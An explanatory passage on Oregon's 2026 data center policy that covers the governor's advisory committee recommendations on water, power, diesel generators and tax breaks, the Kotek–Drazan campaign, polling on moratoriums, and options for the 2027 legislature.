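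In August, Hoffman ruled out recommending a moratorium. "That was not our charge," she said, according to States Newsroom's *Kotek data center advisors say no moratoriums, call for more state-local partnership* (2026). The charge supports her, since it was about how Oregon should pursue this kind of development. Her answer means that the committee didn't weigh a moratorium and reject it. Kotek went further than her advisers when she endorsed a moratorium a month later, but she didn't contradict their findings.

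### A report that came after the election

The committee was supposed to give Kotek a cost-benefit analysis by mid-September and a final report by October. Instead, it released a 20-page document called "preliminary learnings and questions" on September 10. The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026) reported that the document contained more considerations than conclusions and that Kotek had recently changed the committee's instructions. The public had until October 24 to comment, and the deadline for the final report moved to the end of the year.

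Voters therefore chose a governor on November 3 without seeing the recommendations Kotek had said she was waiting for. Asked about the new schedule, her spokesperson Luke Harkins said the state needed "to get this right." Nothing public suggests that she delayed the report because of the election, but the delay meant she didn't have to accept or reject a cut in tax breaks during the campaign.

### What the committee knew about water, power and taxes

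In its August discussion, the committee treated data centers' water use as a minor issue. Members reasoned that many data centers recycle their cooling water and that an average one needs much less than a large irrigated farm. Amazon's Courtney Lee made a similar comparison to legislators in September.

States Newsroom pointed out that the members didn't discuss northeast Oregon's nitrate problem or Google's use of nearly 40% of the city water in The Dalles. These are serious omissions. A data center that uses less water than a farm can still take a large share of a small city's supply.

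The members worried more about electricity, including whether the regional grid could keep up and whether Oregon could still meet its climate goals. They discussed requiring developers to build large batteries or clean power plants that would serve local needs as well as their own.

They agreed that it should be much easier for the public to see what each tax deal costs and how many jobs it creates. Dorran and officials from Prineville seem to have persuaded the committee that data centers help rural economies. Prineville's city manager, Steve Forrester, said unemployment there was 20% after timber mills closed in the 1990s and 6% after Facebook's data centers arrived. The data centers probably contributed to the drop, but they don't explain all of it, because many other things changed over those years.

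In its final report, the committee asks data centers to disclose their monthly water intake, consumption and wastewater return, along with peak electricity demand, backup generation and the value of their tax breaks, McNamara reported. The request suggests the state doesn't routinely get these figures for every site. Boardman's residents still couldn't tell from wastewater volumes how much nitrate the water contains.

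### The December recommendations

Several of the committee's other proposals would affect Eastern Oregon more than the September state-land order did. *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026) and *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy* (2026), two unsigned articles in the local news outlet The Portland Focal, describe the proposals in more detail than McNamara does, though they don't agree on everything.

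The strictest proposal would require data centers to use renewable diesel by 2028 and phase out all diesel generators by 2029. If the rule covered existing sites, companies would have to replace more than 2,000 generators within about two years of a law passing in 2027. Amazon, which has promised only to add pollution controls at its new data centers, would have to give up diesel altogether, perhaps in favor of batteries.

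New data centers would also have to run on clean energy, and existing ones would get four years to switch. If lawmakers apply this requirement to data center owners, it could cover Amazon's sites around Boardman, even though the POWER Act doesn't cover their utility. Large data centers would have to help pay for the grid and use less power when regional demand spikes.

The committee also wants to keep data centers off the two most valuable classes of farmland. That might not stop Amazon's "exascale" project, because the land was used for grazing, which often takes place on poorer soil, and the county has already rezoned it. Another proposal would create a 1,500-foot zone around homes and schools, which one article describes as a review zone and the other as a required buffer. Either would have covered the Walton family's home, 450 feet from an Amazon complex.

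Developers would have to name their ultimate corporate parent in permit, land-use and tax applications. In Salem, Verrus applied through a subsidiary, Alderstone, and would have had to identify itself under this rule.

The articles also differ on how the tax breaks would be cut. The first describes a 50% reduction in the tax breaks, as McNamara does, while the second describes halving their duration. The two would save a company the same amount if its tax bill never changed, but equipment is usually worth most when it is new, so a full exemption for half as long would save it more. The committee would also stop companies from claiming incentives for replacement equipment, which could cost Amazon a lot over 15 years because it has to replace its servers several times.

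Sam Diaz, who runs the land-use group 1000 Friends of Oregon, told lawmakers to end the tax breaks entirely. Data centers paid $60.2 million in property tax in the latest year on record and avoided about $450 million, according to The Oregonian's analysis. They paid about 12% of what they would have owed without the breaks, close to the 10 cents on the dollar in Jim Doherty's example.

### Kotek and Drazan

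Kotek's Republican opponent, Christine Drazan, made data centers an issue in the governor's race over the summer. She accused Kotek of supporting "tax giveaways" for more than a decade. Around the start of September, Drazan's campaign launched an advertisement that suggested Kotek had "rolled out the red carpet" for the industry.

Parts of Kotek's record gave Drazan grounds for criticism. As a state representative in 2012, Kotek voted for a bill that taxed tech companies in enterprise zones only on their physical property, not on the value of their brand or network. In 2026, she supported wider enterprise zone tax breaks before backing the amendment that halted new ones for data centers.

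Drazan's position was hardly tougher on the industry. On August 25, she said she wouldn't roll back the tax breaks data centers already used, although she complained that they could qualify too easily. She supported communities that turned data centers away but opposed an "arbitrary moratorium." Nanguneri reported that Drazan had also voted to keep a state income tax break that lets businesses, including data centers, deduct the full cost of certain equipment immediately.

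Kotek mainly attacked Drazan's vote against the POWER Act. On August 7, the same day Kotek endorsed local moratoriums, her campaign criticized that vote and Drazan's opposition to the state's climate program. Kotek's spokesperson said data centers should "pay their fair share" and commit to clean energy.

In August, the two candidates differed less than their attacks suggested. Both supported a community's right to refuse data centers, and neither appears to have promised to end the 15-year rural exemptions that help Amazon. The difference became much clearer after Kotek endorsed a statewide moratorium in September and paused permits in October.

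### The DHM Research poll

Public opinion gave both candidates good reason to sound critical of data centers. In late July, the Portland-area polling firm DHM Research found that 71% of Oregonians had a negative view of them. KLCC reported that 36% of voters favored a moratorium and nearly 75% opposed tax breaks to attract data centers. States Newsroom, apparently citing the same poll, reported that two-thirds supported a pause on new data centers used for AI.

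The gap between 36% and two-thirds is large, and none of these news reports included the exact questions or DHM's sample size. Voters may have been more willing to pause AI data centers than all data centers, or the 36% may be those who chose a moratorium from a list of several policies. OPB's fall poll, in which nearly two-thirds favored a temporary ban, suggests that 36% understates support for some kind of pause.

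The finding on tax breaks is easier to interpret and may encourage lawmakers to start with those. A cut that included the long-term rural exemption would affect Morrow and Umatilla counties far more than HB 4084 did.

In a Democratic primary earlier in the year, newcomer Myrna Muñoz defeated Sen. Janeen Sollman of Hillsboro after a campaign in which opposition to data centers was central. John Horvick of DHM Research said candidates could benefit from portraying an opponent as responsible for bringing in data centers.

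### Kotek's reelection

Kotek won re-election, defeating Drazan as she had in 2022. *Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek projected to win re-election* (VanderHart and Dake, 2026) reported that she led 51.8% to 45.5% in early returns. Drazan conceded on November 6.

That day, Kotek told reporters that voters had preferred her vision for Oregon, according to VanderHart's *‘I’m back to work’* (2026). Associated Press' *Democrat Tina Kotek wins reelection for governor in Oregon* (2026) described a campaign about homelessness, mental health and education, not data centers, so the result is weak evidence that voters support a data center moratorium. Her reelection does mean that any moratorium bill passed in 2027 would go to a governor who has already said she supports the idea.

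The Portland Focal reported that Kotek has since said she wants data center reforms within 60 days of the start of the session. That deadline would fall around March, before the permit pause ends on July 1.

### What the legislature could pass

Lawmakers have several options, and they could combine them. They might, for example, pass a moratorium that lasts until the committee's rules take effect.

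| Option | New projects on private land in Eastern Oregon | Existing data centers there |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year moratorium | Large projects wait three years | Keep operating, with expansions depending on the wording |
| Moratorium until Oregon's terms are met | Wait until the conditions in the law are met | Keep operating, with expansions depending on the wording |
| The committee's siting, energy and generator rules | Can go ahead if they comply | May have to switch to clean power and give up diesel |
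| Cut in tax breaks | Can go ahead at a higher cost | Probably keep current agreements |
| No new law | Can go ahead once DEQ resumes issuing permits | No change |

Either moratorium would remove the distinction David Sykes made in September between state land and private land. Counties have to follow state land-use law, so Morrow County couldn't approve a project that the legislature had banned. The bill would still have to define a "new" data center. Lawmakers could exempt projects that already have county approval, such as Amazon's campus beside the Boardman Airport, or make them wait.

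A moratorium would also delay income for local governments. Based on the City of Umatilla's own estimate of its yearly losses, a three-year moratorium could delay about $7.5 million in tax payments there. If the rest of the state wanted the moratorium, lawmakers from Eastern Oregon would have a reasonable case for compensating their towns for the delayed revenue.

The committee's rules would allow more construction but could also clean up existing sites, so they might help the Waltons and others who already live beside a data center more than a three-year pause would.

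Cutting tax breaks would leave Amazon to decide whether to build anyway or go to another state. Local governments would lose some bargaining power in either case.

Any of these laws could take effect too late to prevent new permits. Under Oregon's constitution, a new law can't take effect until 90 days after the session ends unless it includes an emergency clause. If lawmakers passed a moratorium in late June without that clause, it would begin in late September, almost three months after the permit pause ends. DEQ could issue permits in that gap, and it may have several drafts ready by then.

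Oregon's constitution doesn't allow an emergency clause in a tax law, so a cut in tax breaks couldn't take effect until around the time the HB 4084 halt ends. Until then, Morrow and Umatilla counties could keep signing 15-year agreements on the current terms, unless lawmakers made the cut apply to agreements signed earlier in the year.
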